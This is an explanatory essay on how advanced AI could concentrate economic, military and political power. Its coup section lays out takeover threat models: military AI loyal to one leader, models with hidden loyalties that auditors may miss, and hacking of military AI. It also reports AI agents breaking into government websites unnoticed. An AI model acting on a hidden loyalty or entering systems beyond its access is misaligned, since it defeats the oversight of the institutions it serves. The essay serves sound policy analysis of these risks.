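Here K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and c is a constant. The exponent ρ is negative if capital mostly needs workers, and positive if it can easily replace them. Suppose capital starts with a third of all income, and then capital per worker grows 100-fold. Capital's share falls to about 5% if ρ is −0.5 and rises to about 83% if ρ is +0.5.

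The evidence suggests that ρ has been negative. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour in the United States. But if robots and AI could do all the work, using more capital would no longer require more people, and capital's share of income would approach 100%. Wages could still be high in absolute terms while becoming a tiny fraction of the total.

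That would make society much less equal, because capital is distributed much less equally than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the shares held by households, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorest 50% own 1%. Real estate makes up about half of the wealth of that poorest 50%, and modest houses would be of little use to an automated economy.

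For example, suppose the richest tenth of people earn 25% of wages and own 93% of shares. If 30% of income goes to shareholders and the rest to workers, the richest tenth receives about 45% of all income. If 90% goes to shareholders, the richest tenth receives 86%.

Inequality could then keep growing. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, Trammell and Patel think the income Gini might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But rich people tend to save more, and some of the best investments are closed to small savers. The private share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. (Anthropic's listing opened one large AI company to ordinary investors, but only after most of its growth in value.)

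Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine their underused labour with imported machines and methods. If labour no longer mattered, countries' relative incomes would roughly follow the capital each already had.

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steeply progressive global tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. Automation would also make such a tax harder to enforce, because a robot factory doesn't need to be near skilled workers and its owner can easily build the next one where taxes are lower. If capital doubled every year, then within a year a country that raised its tax could have half as much of an investor's capital as its low-tax neighbour.

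### Replies to Trammell and Patel

Their essay drew several replies within weeks, including Ben Thompson's *AI and the Human Condition* in Stratechery. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, Thompson thinks it is contradictory to imagine AI that dominates everything while today's property laws survive. He also points out that people found new kinds of valuable work after machines replaced most farm labour.

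The farming comparison is only partly reassuring. Former farm workers could move to factories and offices because machines couldn't yet do those jobs. Under full automation, people would keep well-paid work only if customers strongly preferred a human to a good and much cheaper machine. Customers might feel that way about nurses, athletes or priests, but it is hard to know how much of the economy such preferences could support.

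Thompson's point about property is stronger, because Trammell and Patel's forecast requires courts that still work. One reader of the essay raised the related problem that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, which AI would spot before human investors did, and that AI systems could eventually own nearly everything. This departs from the assumption that AI obeys its owners, but it also gives a reason to doubt that a broad index fund would keep up.

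In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht questions the claims that labour's share would go to zero and that a global tax is the only remedy. He complains that the essay treats several separate issues as one, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz argues more broadly that debates like this one often rest on unstated assumptions that are false or even absurd.

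These replies cast more doubt on predictions about the very long run than on those about the next decade or two. Ownership could matter much more than it does now without labour's share falling to zero. In the example above, the richest tenth would receive about two-thirds of all income if capital's share rose only to 60%.

Many AI experts worry about the near term as well. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025. Even with practical safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 above 10% for both inequality and unemployment, taken as one risk, and the centralisation of power. But the survey counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, which is less than a thousandth of a year's world output, so it shows little about permanent inequality.

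### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Suppose one country produces 25% of world output and grows by 20% a year, while all the others grow by 3%. At first it produces a third as much as the rest combined. To reach 90% of the total it must produce nine times as much as they do, so the ratio has to grow 27-fold. It grows by a factor of 1.20/1.03 each year, so this takes ln 27 ÷ ln(1.20/1.03), or about 22 years. Faster growth elsewhere makes a big difference:

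| Leader's growth | Others' growth | Years to pass 50% | Years to pass 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 7 | 22 |
| 20% | 15% | 26 | 77 |
| 50% | 3% | 3 | 9 |
| 50% | 30% | 8 | 23 |

The other countries don't get poorer in any of these cases. After 22 years at 3% growth, they would be nearly twice as rich as at the start, but they would have lost bargaining power and possibly the ability to defend themselves.

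The calculation also assumes that others never match the leader's growth rate. If they matched it after five years, the leader's share would stop rising at 42% if it were growing 20% a year, or at 69% if it were growing 50% a year.

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets bigger. AI and robots could produce more AI and robots, so more output would add labour, which would raise output further. In Davidson's simplest equation, a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. If the larger country starts at 4% a year and the smaller at 2%, the larger economy goes from twice the size of the smaller to six times in 20 years. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much.

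But if the other countries trade freely with one another, they form a single economy with 75% of world output, and that economy would outgrow the leader. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world by itself. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the US to about 70%. The US and its allies together already have more than half.

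A leader that cut itself off from other countries would also lose output, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of world output, and if its economy later doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover. More plausibly, it would separate gradually or use the threat of separating to get better terms of trade.

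Davidson's biggest doubt is whether a leader could stop its technology from spreading. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make money by telling, say, German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales, which would take unusual coordination. Davidson thinks a bloc of democracies might do it to exclude authoritarian rivals, as American export controls on AI chips already do to some extent. A small group that had seized power might do it too.

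A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying once AI does the research. No human employees would know the secrets, so none could leak them, and spies couldn't join an all-AI company. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This may be right about research secrets, but it's less convincing about products, because a buyer can take a robot apart to copy it.

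Davidson thinks a single company could conceivably outgrow the world too, though he considers it unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It would then have to build more physical capital than the $400 trillion or so that everyone else owns, before a rival caught up. If it started with $1 trillion, its capital would have to double nine times. To do that in nine months, its factories would have to double every month, but Davidson estimates that each doubling would take about a year after human-level AI. He later added that much faster doubling was more plausible if an intelligence explosion came first. The government would also have strong security reasons to step in.

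### Early claims on scarce resources

Technological leads tend to disappear as others catch up. Ownership of scarce assets can last much longer, so a leader that expects to be overtaken has good reason to buy them early.

Land is still cheap in many places. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Natural resources earn only about 5% of world income today, so owning all of them wouldn't make anyone dominant. But Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the available space. Someone who foresaw that rise could buy land long before its price reflected it.

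Sites with electricity are already scarce. Akimitsu reports that a typical new American power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. A company that already has enough power therefore has a much longer lead over its rivals in electricity than any developer has in AI models. Rivals can avoid the queue by building abroad or generating their own power, but both take time.

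Minerals can be a bottleneck even when they add little to a chip's cost. A tenfold rise in the price of gallium would hardly matter, but a chip that needs gallium can't be made without it. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. But gallium occurs in ordinary aluminium ore, and China's dominance comes from its refineries. Other countries could build their own, so this kind of control is easier to undo than ownership of a unique deposit.

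A leader that hoarded chips wouldn't keep its advantage for long, because AI chips lose about 30% of their value each year, which leaves 17% after five years. Reserving future production would work better. A developer that booked most of TSMC's packaging capacity could hold back every rival without owning a factory. But TSMC would have reason to refuse, since agreeing would make it dependent on one customer. Governments might also intervene.

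Space could offer the most lasting advantage. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Davidson argues that a country with 90% of world output would eventually lose its lead as others reached the same technological limits. But if it first claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, it could keep that share permanently. It isn't clear whether a country with 60% of output could claim more than 60% of those resources, because others would see the danger and might try to stop it.

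### Why all this might happen slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will be transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to take much longer to change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that safety-critical fields adopt AI decades after its invention.

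Emergencies don't remove these delays completely. Forethought notes that a key American meeting on authorising Pfizer's Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, partly because the regulator has to announce such meetings 15 days ahead.

Slow adoption would help competitors. If hospitals take ten years to reorganise around AI, a developer with a six-month lead will have served few of them before its rivals have an equally good product. Kapoor and colleagues also expect very capable models to remain widely available, which would keep prices down.

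Revenue figures give some support to both sides. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the generative AI market was worth $3 billion in 2023. Anthropic alone earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than five times as much, but that was only about 0.03% of world output over those six months. Even if its revenue tripled every year, Anthropic would take more than five years to reach a tenth of today's world output.

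The argument is weakest for companies and countries that don't have to wait for others to adapt. A new company can organise itself around AI from the start, and a developer that uses its best model to design chips or trade shares doesn't need other organisations to adopt it. A government that wants fast growth can change its own rules. But these users still face physical limits, and AI may be worse at open-ended work than at tasks with clear answers. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

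Developers' prices and purchases would provide early evidence of which side is right. If competition and slow adoption are limiting the advantage, leading developers will keep charging little more than their running costs, and customers will still be able to switch between them. Rising profit margins would suggest that a lead is becoming valuable. It would be more worrying if a developer stopped selling its best model, entered its customers' industries, and bought far more power and chip capacity than it needed to serve its customers.

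## Working out the military and geopolitical advantage

A much richer country can't always impose its will on a poorer one. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has little leverage over anything Russia considers vital, because Russia could respond with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave this example in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Whether the first state with superintelligence could dominate the others depends largely on whether AI could neutralise their nuclear weapons.

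### The argument that the leader would dominate

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that it could. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI takes over most weapons research, so a lead of months in AI becomes a lead of years in weapons.
2. The leader finds weaknesses in its rivals' computer networks faster than they can repair them. It could then disrupt their power grids, communications and military command.
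3. Automated factories produce drones and other weapons in huge numbers, and AI operates them, so the size of the army no longer depends on recruits.
4. The leader learns to find its rivals' nuclear forces, block their orders or shoot down their missiles, and stops fearing retaliation.

A state that completed all four steps could make its rivals close their AI projects, which would entrench its lead.

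*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", with which a state could subdue most opponents but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation, from a "strategic monopoly", with which it would no longer have to fear retaliation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

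Dominance below the nuclear level is more plausible, since smaller technical leads have already decided wars. Drones, for example, helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. The political scientist James Fearon mentions this case in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), but he expects AI to have a limited effect on conventional war. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained units and thousands of small decisions. Better targeting may also help defenders more than attackers, who have to cross open ground. Fearon accepts that a state could gain a lot, at least briefly, if it alone could secure its own networks and disable its enemy's.

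### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would survive

North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. AI could make one side much stronger without making it care more about the outcome.

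To escape this, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, even with superintelligence. A first strike would require thousands of things to go right at once, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. An AI also can't work out some information by thinking harder, such as which plan a general will choose by tossing a coin in private.

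The defender could also respond by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, keeping submarines in protected waters, or developing weapons that missile defences can't stop. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, largely agree. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could be disastrous for the attacker. Destroying the enemy's government might not prevent a counterattack either. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed.

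### How certain would an attacker have to be?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, gives a simple formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the attack itself. If I is 1 and D is 1,000, the results are:

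| Chance of disarming the enemy | Prize needed to justify the attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,002 |
| 90% | 112 |
| 99% | 11 |

AI could therefore weaken deterrence a lot without making a first strike certain to succeed. Raising the chance of success from 90% to 99% cuts the necessary prize by nine-tenths. Missile defence that stopped only some of the surviving weapons would also lower the necessary prize, by reducing D.

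But the formula assumes that the attacker knows π, and Fearon argues that it wouldn't, because of the problem with rehearsal. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Specialists also disagree about D. Most academics think even a tenth of the Russian arsenal would do intolerable damage, while American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty.

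### Answers to Fearon

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the high cost of missile defence has so far protected deterrence more than physical limits have. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million, every dollar one side spends on missiles forces the other to spend ten on defence. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the rival could no longer afford to keep up by building more missiles.

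Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, but the example depends on interceptors becoming a hundred times cheaper. At the two rocket companies he examined, research and administration made up about 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper production and parts. Pimpale gives reasons to expect some savings there. For instance, a navigation device for satellites can sell for over $100,000, though its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

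Countermeasures also take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. A leader would also face delays in building satellites or interceptors, but these could be much shorter if AI had automated its factories.

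Winter-Levy suggests comparing how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage with how quickly other states can adapt. If they adapt too slowly, they may go through periods when their weapons are vulnerable. Something like this happened between the 1960s and 1980s, when the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union. The next such period could be harder to notice, because a state might get better at analysing intelligence it already collects without building anything its rivals could see.

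The forum essay *Superintelligence vs the second strike* argues that nuclear weapons would mainly delay the eventual loss of independence of a state without comparable AI. Whoever leads in AI could demand one small concession after another, none of them worth a nuclear war. The essay acknowledges that this plan could fail because nobody can reliably predict which demand would provoke the nuclear state into escalating.

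Rendall and colleagues accuse Fearon of discounting superintelligence because it is hard to imagine. They note that viruses were once hard to imagine too, and biological warfare is now a real danger. The criticism is partly fair, but difficulty imagining a superintelligent attacker doesn't in itself make decoys and disconnected command systems less useful.

A state with varied nuclear forces and several years' warning could probably keep its deterrent. A state with a small arsenal would have much less reason to be confident of that if a rival's research suddenly became ten times faster. The great majority of countries have no nuclear weapons, so the deterrence in Fearon's argument would not directly protect them.

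### How fear causes harm before anyone has a lead

In 1995 Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, since both sides could save lives and money by agreeing to the likely result in advance. His two main reasons were that states hide their real strength and resolve, and that they can't always trust each other to keep a bargain. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks both apply to superintelligence, especially the second. If the leading country promised to leave its rival alone, nobody could hold it to that promise once it dominated the world, so the rival might prefer to fight while it still could.

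The United States seriously discussed a preventive attack to cripple China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but decided against it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a preventive attack over AI might not happen either, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not work, and the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an obvious intelligence explosion could frighten a government more than those missiles did. A crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories could give that government an occasion to attack.

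The leader might also attack first. Forethought points out that a military power about to lose its advantage, for example because it expects others to develop effective missile defences, could feel pressure to strike before that happens.

Waiting was relatively safe in the Cold War, because a state that could retaliate had little reason to attack first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion for AI, because holding back does not stop a rival from causing a catastrophe. But the paper's model assumes that whoever comes second ends up with practically nothing. If Fearon is right, the loser keeps its nuclear weapons and can safely wait. Karl Mueller of the research institute RAND argues, also in the Perry World House collection, that leaders' beliefs about AI may affect the risk of war more than its actual capabilities do.

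The balance of power would also be hard to estimate, because inspectors can't count AI capability the way they count missiles. Two governments might therefore each expect to win. A state falling behind might also automate the decision to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed its leadership.

Racing can also make developers less careful. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote another chapter in the collection, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers had days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. Brundage acknowledges that better procedures explain some of that change. Governments could take much bigger risks than companies. Rendall and colleagues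 quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues hope to make this fear a source of stability. If any state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly interfering with its training runs and go as far as attacking its data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would try. This is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

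Hendrycks and colleagues think the world is already close to this situation and want to make it safer. They propose that states explain in advance how they might escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of their projects to prevent false alarms.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it:

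1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States will back down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the threat works as intended. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. That is a high risk for a policy meant to keep the peace, though a race without MAIM would also be dangerous.

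In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to attack, because no clear line separates a dangerous AI project from an ordinary one. Each would watch the other obsessively and might start a war by mistake.

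Delaney has partial answers to this. Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but the uncertainty still deters them. China could also begin with small cyberattacks, which would show how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate.

Mazarr's objection to the Cold War comparison is harder to answer. Mutual assured destruction was relatively stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM works only if striking first remains effective. States therefore have an incentive under MAIM to leave their AI projects exposed. Delaney's list of policies that would suit MAIM's supporters includes avoiding the very highest level of cybersecurity. Weak security would also help spies and criminals steal the models.

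Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they disperse and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the American AI industry more resilient. These measures would reduce the temptation to strike first, but they would also make it harder to stop a country that really was trying to dominate the world.

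### Should anyone race?

Some people accept that a race is dangerous but still want democracies to win it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that democracies could turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage and bring about an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that once the United States was clearly winning, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous AI. The United States could also use part of its lead to make AI safe. The main argument for this plan is that an authoritarian government with superintelligence might never have to give up power.

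Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States had won, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator in the United States. They also see little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead to improve safety. Like any promise from a future hegemon, the offer to China would require Beijing to trust a government that no longer needed its agreement.

Rendall and colleagues think nobody should race to build superintelligence. If it would be decisive, others have good reason to attack before anyone finishes it, and if it wouldn't be, coming second is less of a disaster. Two of these researchers made a similar case in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which warns that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence even if a state only appeared able to disarm its rivals.

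The leading countries could share safety research without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accident on either side would have been bad for both. Stopping the development of superintelligence would be much harder, because states would have to accept intrusive inspections and better algorithms might eventually let people build it on widely available hardware.

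Mazarr thinks both sides of this argument exaggerate how suddenly the advantage would appear. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. In his view, no single moment would let one country take over, and the more likely dangers along the way are terrorism, cyberattacks and accidents.

METR's finding that AI is already accelerating AI research makes gradual progress in software less certain than Mazarr suggests. His case for gradual progress is stronger for weapons, which take years to test and build. A government that isn't sure how fast AI will advance can still protect its nuclear command systems and share safety research, since both would be useful whether progress is fast or slow.

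### Is China racing?

The public evidence suggests that China wants to be strong in AI but isn't making an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues don't see the secrecy and technology controls that were typical of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models, which would be odd if they were pursuing a decisive lead. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese officials' views describe the officials as expecting a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

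Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, goes further and calls the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". American technology companies do benefit from the story, because fear of China helps them argue against regulation, but that doesn't make it false.

Some evidence points the other way. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made human-level AI the company's primary objective, although a company's goal isn't necessarily the state's. The large state funds for chips and AI are consistent with either view, since China would want a secure supply of chips even if it had no interest in superintelligence. A country also gives up less by publishing weights when it is behind, and doing so takes customers away from the leader. China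 could also have a secret military project, but it would need a lot of the country's limited supply of advanced chips.

Mueller describes another possibility, in which China lets American companies pay for the discoveries, copies them and then puts AI to better use. In that case China would have more reason to spy on American laboratories than to attack them. But the strategy works only if copying stays fast enough. If the American lead began to grow quickly, China might switch to racing or sabotage. Delaney adds that Chinese experts are less convinced than American experts that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so China might be late to notice that the lead was growing.

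### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor a frontier AI developer. If AI greatly strengthened conventional forces, these countries would be roughly as vulnerable as weak states were before 1945, which were safe only if a stronger ally would defend them. That ally might also supply their AI.

That kind of dependence can quickly become a problem. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to put pressure on its government. The June 2026 order against Anthropic applied even to citizens of allied countries. A country that used American models to run its hospitals, tax system and air defences would find it hard to refuse its supplier's demands. Open-weight models are a useful fallback because no foreign government can recall them, but they lag behind the best models, and that lag could matter much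 more if progress sped up.

Dependence also runs the other way, because the leading developers need things from abroad:

| Source of leverage | Who has it | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Netherlands | Prevent new factories from opening | Some essential parts come from the United States |
| Advanced chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Cut off the supply of new AI chips | Both rely on American military protection |
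| Electricity and sites | Gulf states, Canada, Norway | Set conditions for new data centres | Developers can build elsewhere |
| Minerals | Chile for copper, Congo for cobalt | Raise construction and equipment costs | Buyers can stockpile or find other mines |
| Markets | European Union, Japan, India | Fine or exclude AI companies | Their own businesses lose access to the AI |

The Dutch case shows the strength and limits of this leverage. The United States and China both wanted the machines made by ASML, the Dutch monopolist, but the Netherlands wasn't entirely free to decide who got them. In 2023, after pressure from Washington, it restricted sales of some of the machines to China.

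Most of these threats would take effect slowly. Without new machines or chips, a developer couldn't expand as planned, but its existing data centres would keep running. If its AI could achieve a decisive lead within six months, an embargo would come too late. Countries that can make such threats should therefore bargain early, for example by asking for guaranteed access to the best models in return for chips or electricity. Restricting market access works faster, since a government can fine a company or ban its products within months. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models.

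Countries outside the United States and China would have more bargaining power if they acted together. They produce more than half of world output and control several of the inputs that are hardest to replace. But each would be tempted to make its own deal. The United Arab Emirates has already negotiated separately for American chips, and members of a coalition that withheld land or electricity would have to give up deals like that.

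Nuclear states without frontier developers could also turn to sabotage. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia has little chance of competing otherwise. Non-nuclear countries might respond to a growing American or Chinese lead by seeking nuclear weapons, which would make the world more dangerous even if no AI-armed state ever attacked them.

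A coalition could also try to build its own frontier developer. European governments did something similar when they founded Airbus in 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. A cheaper plan would be to buy chips together and run open-weight models on them. That wouldn't match the best American or Chinese AI, but it would keep hospitals and ministries working if a foreign supplier cut them off.

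## Judging whether a small group could take political power

A country that dominated others through AI could end up under a president, a general or a company head who no longer answered to anybody. Until now, anyone who wanted that much power has needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate.

Soldiers can hinder a leader's attempt to seize power by being slow to obey or by refusing orders, as happened in South Korea on 3 December 2024. The president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but many of the soldiers moved slowly. One commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, an order the commander did not carry out. The 190 lawmakers who got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave way about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office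 the following April. Armed robots built to obey the president could have emptied the chamber before the vote.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives a similar explanation of why coups are rare in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Coups have been common elsewhere, and more than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. AI could therefore make a coup easier without replacing a whole army.

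Dictators also need help to stay in power. A general good enough to win wars is well placed to mount a coup, so rulers often appoint loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes how AI might free them from this trade-off by letting them either watch their subordinates more closely or replace them. China tried closer monitoring with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement or nepotism. Its success upset officials, and local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from them. As for replacement, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced this year that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

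### Three things that would make a coup easier

Forethought's report is about AI that is better than top human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking. The systems available in April 2025 were well short of this. The report lists three risk factors.

One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority if they conflict. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so training the robots to obey that person sounds reasonable. To prevent a coup, the robots would sometimes have to refuse an order that a general insisted was legal, and armies may not want machines that make such judgements. Military AI today follows instructions and leaves legal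 judgements to its human operators.

Another risk is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but really serves someone else. The most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though it could be an official or a foreign government. Unlike a human spy, a single compromised model could work throughout a government. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very hard to give a prominent AI system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. It expected this to get easier as AI took over AI development, and it wasn't sure that detection methods would keep up, especially if auditors had weaker AI than the company they were auditing.

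The last risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Many employees of AI companies can currently use powerful models with few restrictions, and the public gets a more restricted version some months later. As models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to let fewer people use them. AI will also take over the work of many researchers who now need access. Eventually, the chief executive and a few officials might be the only people with unrestricted use of the best AI, and outsiders might not know how capable it was.

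Exclusive access makes the other two problems worse. A president with a far better AI adviser than anyone else has could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and rivals would have nothing comparable to help them spot the plan.

### How a small group might do it

| Route | Who would lead it | What they would need first | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order military AI to seize power | Head of state or senior officer | Robots that can replace soldiers and that put one person's orders first | Rules that require several people to approve orders |
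| Use military AI with a hidden loyalty | Executive at an AI company | An army that relies on the company's AI | Independent audits and several suppliers |
| Hack military AI | Anyone with far better hacking AI | Many armed machines with the same weaknesses | Strong defences and varied software |
| Build weapons in secret | Company head or official | Factories that run without people | The government notices in time |
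| Remove checks from within | Head of government | Loyal AI in government offices, or much better political advice than opponents have | Courts, elections and officials who refuse |

The secret build-up looks like the hardest route, at least for a company, because factories use a lot of electricity and materials, and a government with satellites and tax inspectors has many chances to notice them. Hacking is easier to imagine. According to Görgen, OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the US markets regulator earlier in the year, and the company hadn't noticed at the time. But weapons would be much harder to hack than these websites.

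Removing checks on power from within government needs the least new technology. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI, a tax office could, for example, examine every donor to the opposition without relying on clerks who might refuse or tell a newspaper.

AI can also make it harder for officials to refuse orders long before it can replace them. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power by stalling, leaking, or quietly failing to cooperate, partly because politicians don't see everything they do. AI can now combine personnel records that used to sit in separate systems, which helps a leader find and punish the disloyal. Nagawa wants legislators to update the laws that protect civil servants. China's experience with Zero Trust suggests that officials can sometimes defeat this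 kind of monitoring, but the state still needed those officials.

### Forethought's estimate of 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 26 November 2026), a forum post linked to Forethought's newsletter, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

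Heads of government account for most of the 23%. The two routes that contribute most are a dictatorship getting ahead of democratic countries in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company total only about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government, which could notice it becoming too powerful and stop it.

That reasoning is persuasive for a company acting alone. But a government that depended on the company's AI might not want to stop it, and one of the two largest routes to power requires a company as a partner, which an observer watching only for a chief executive's coup would miss.

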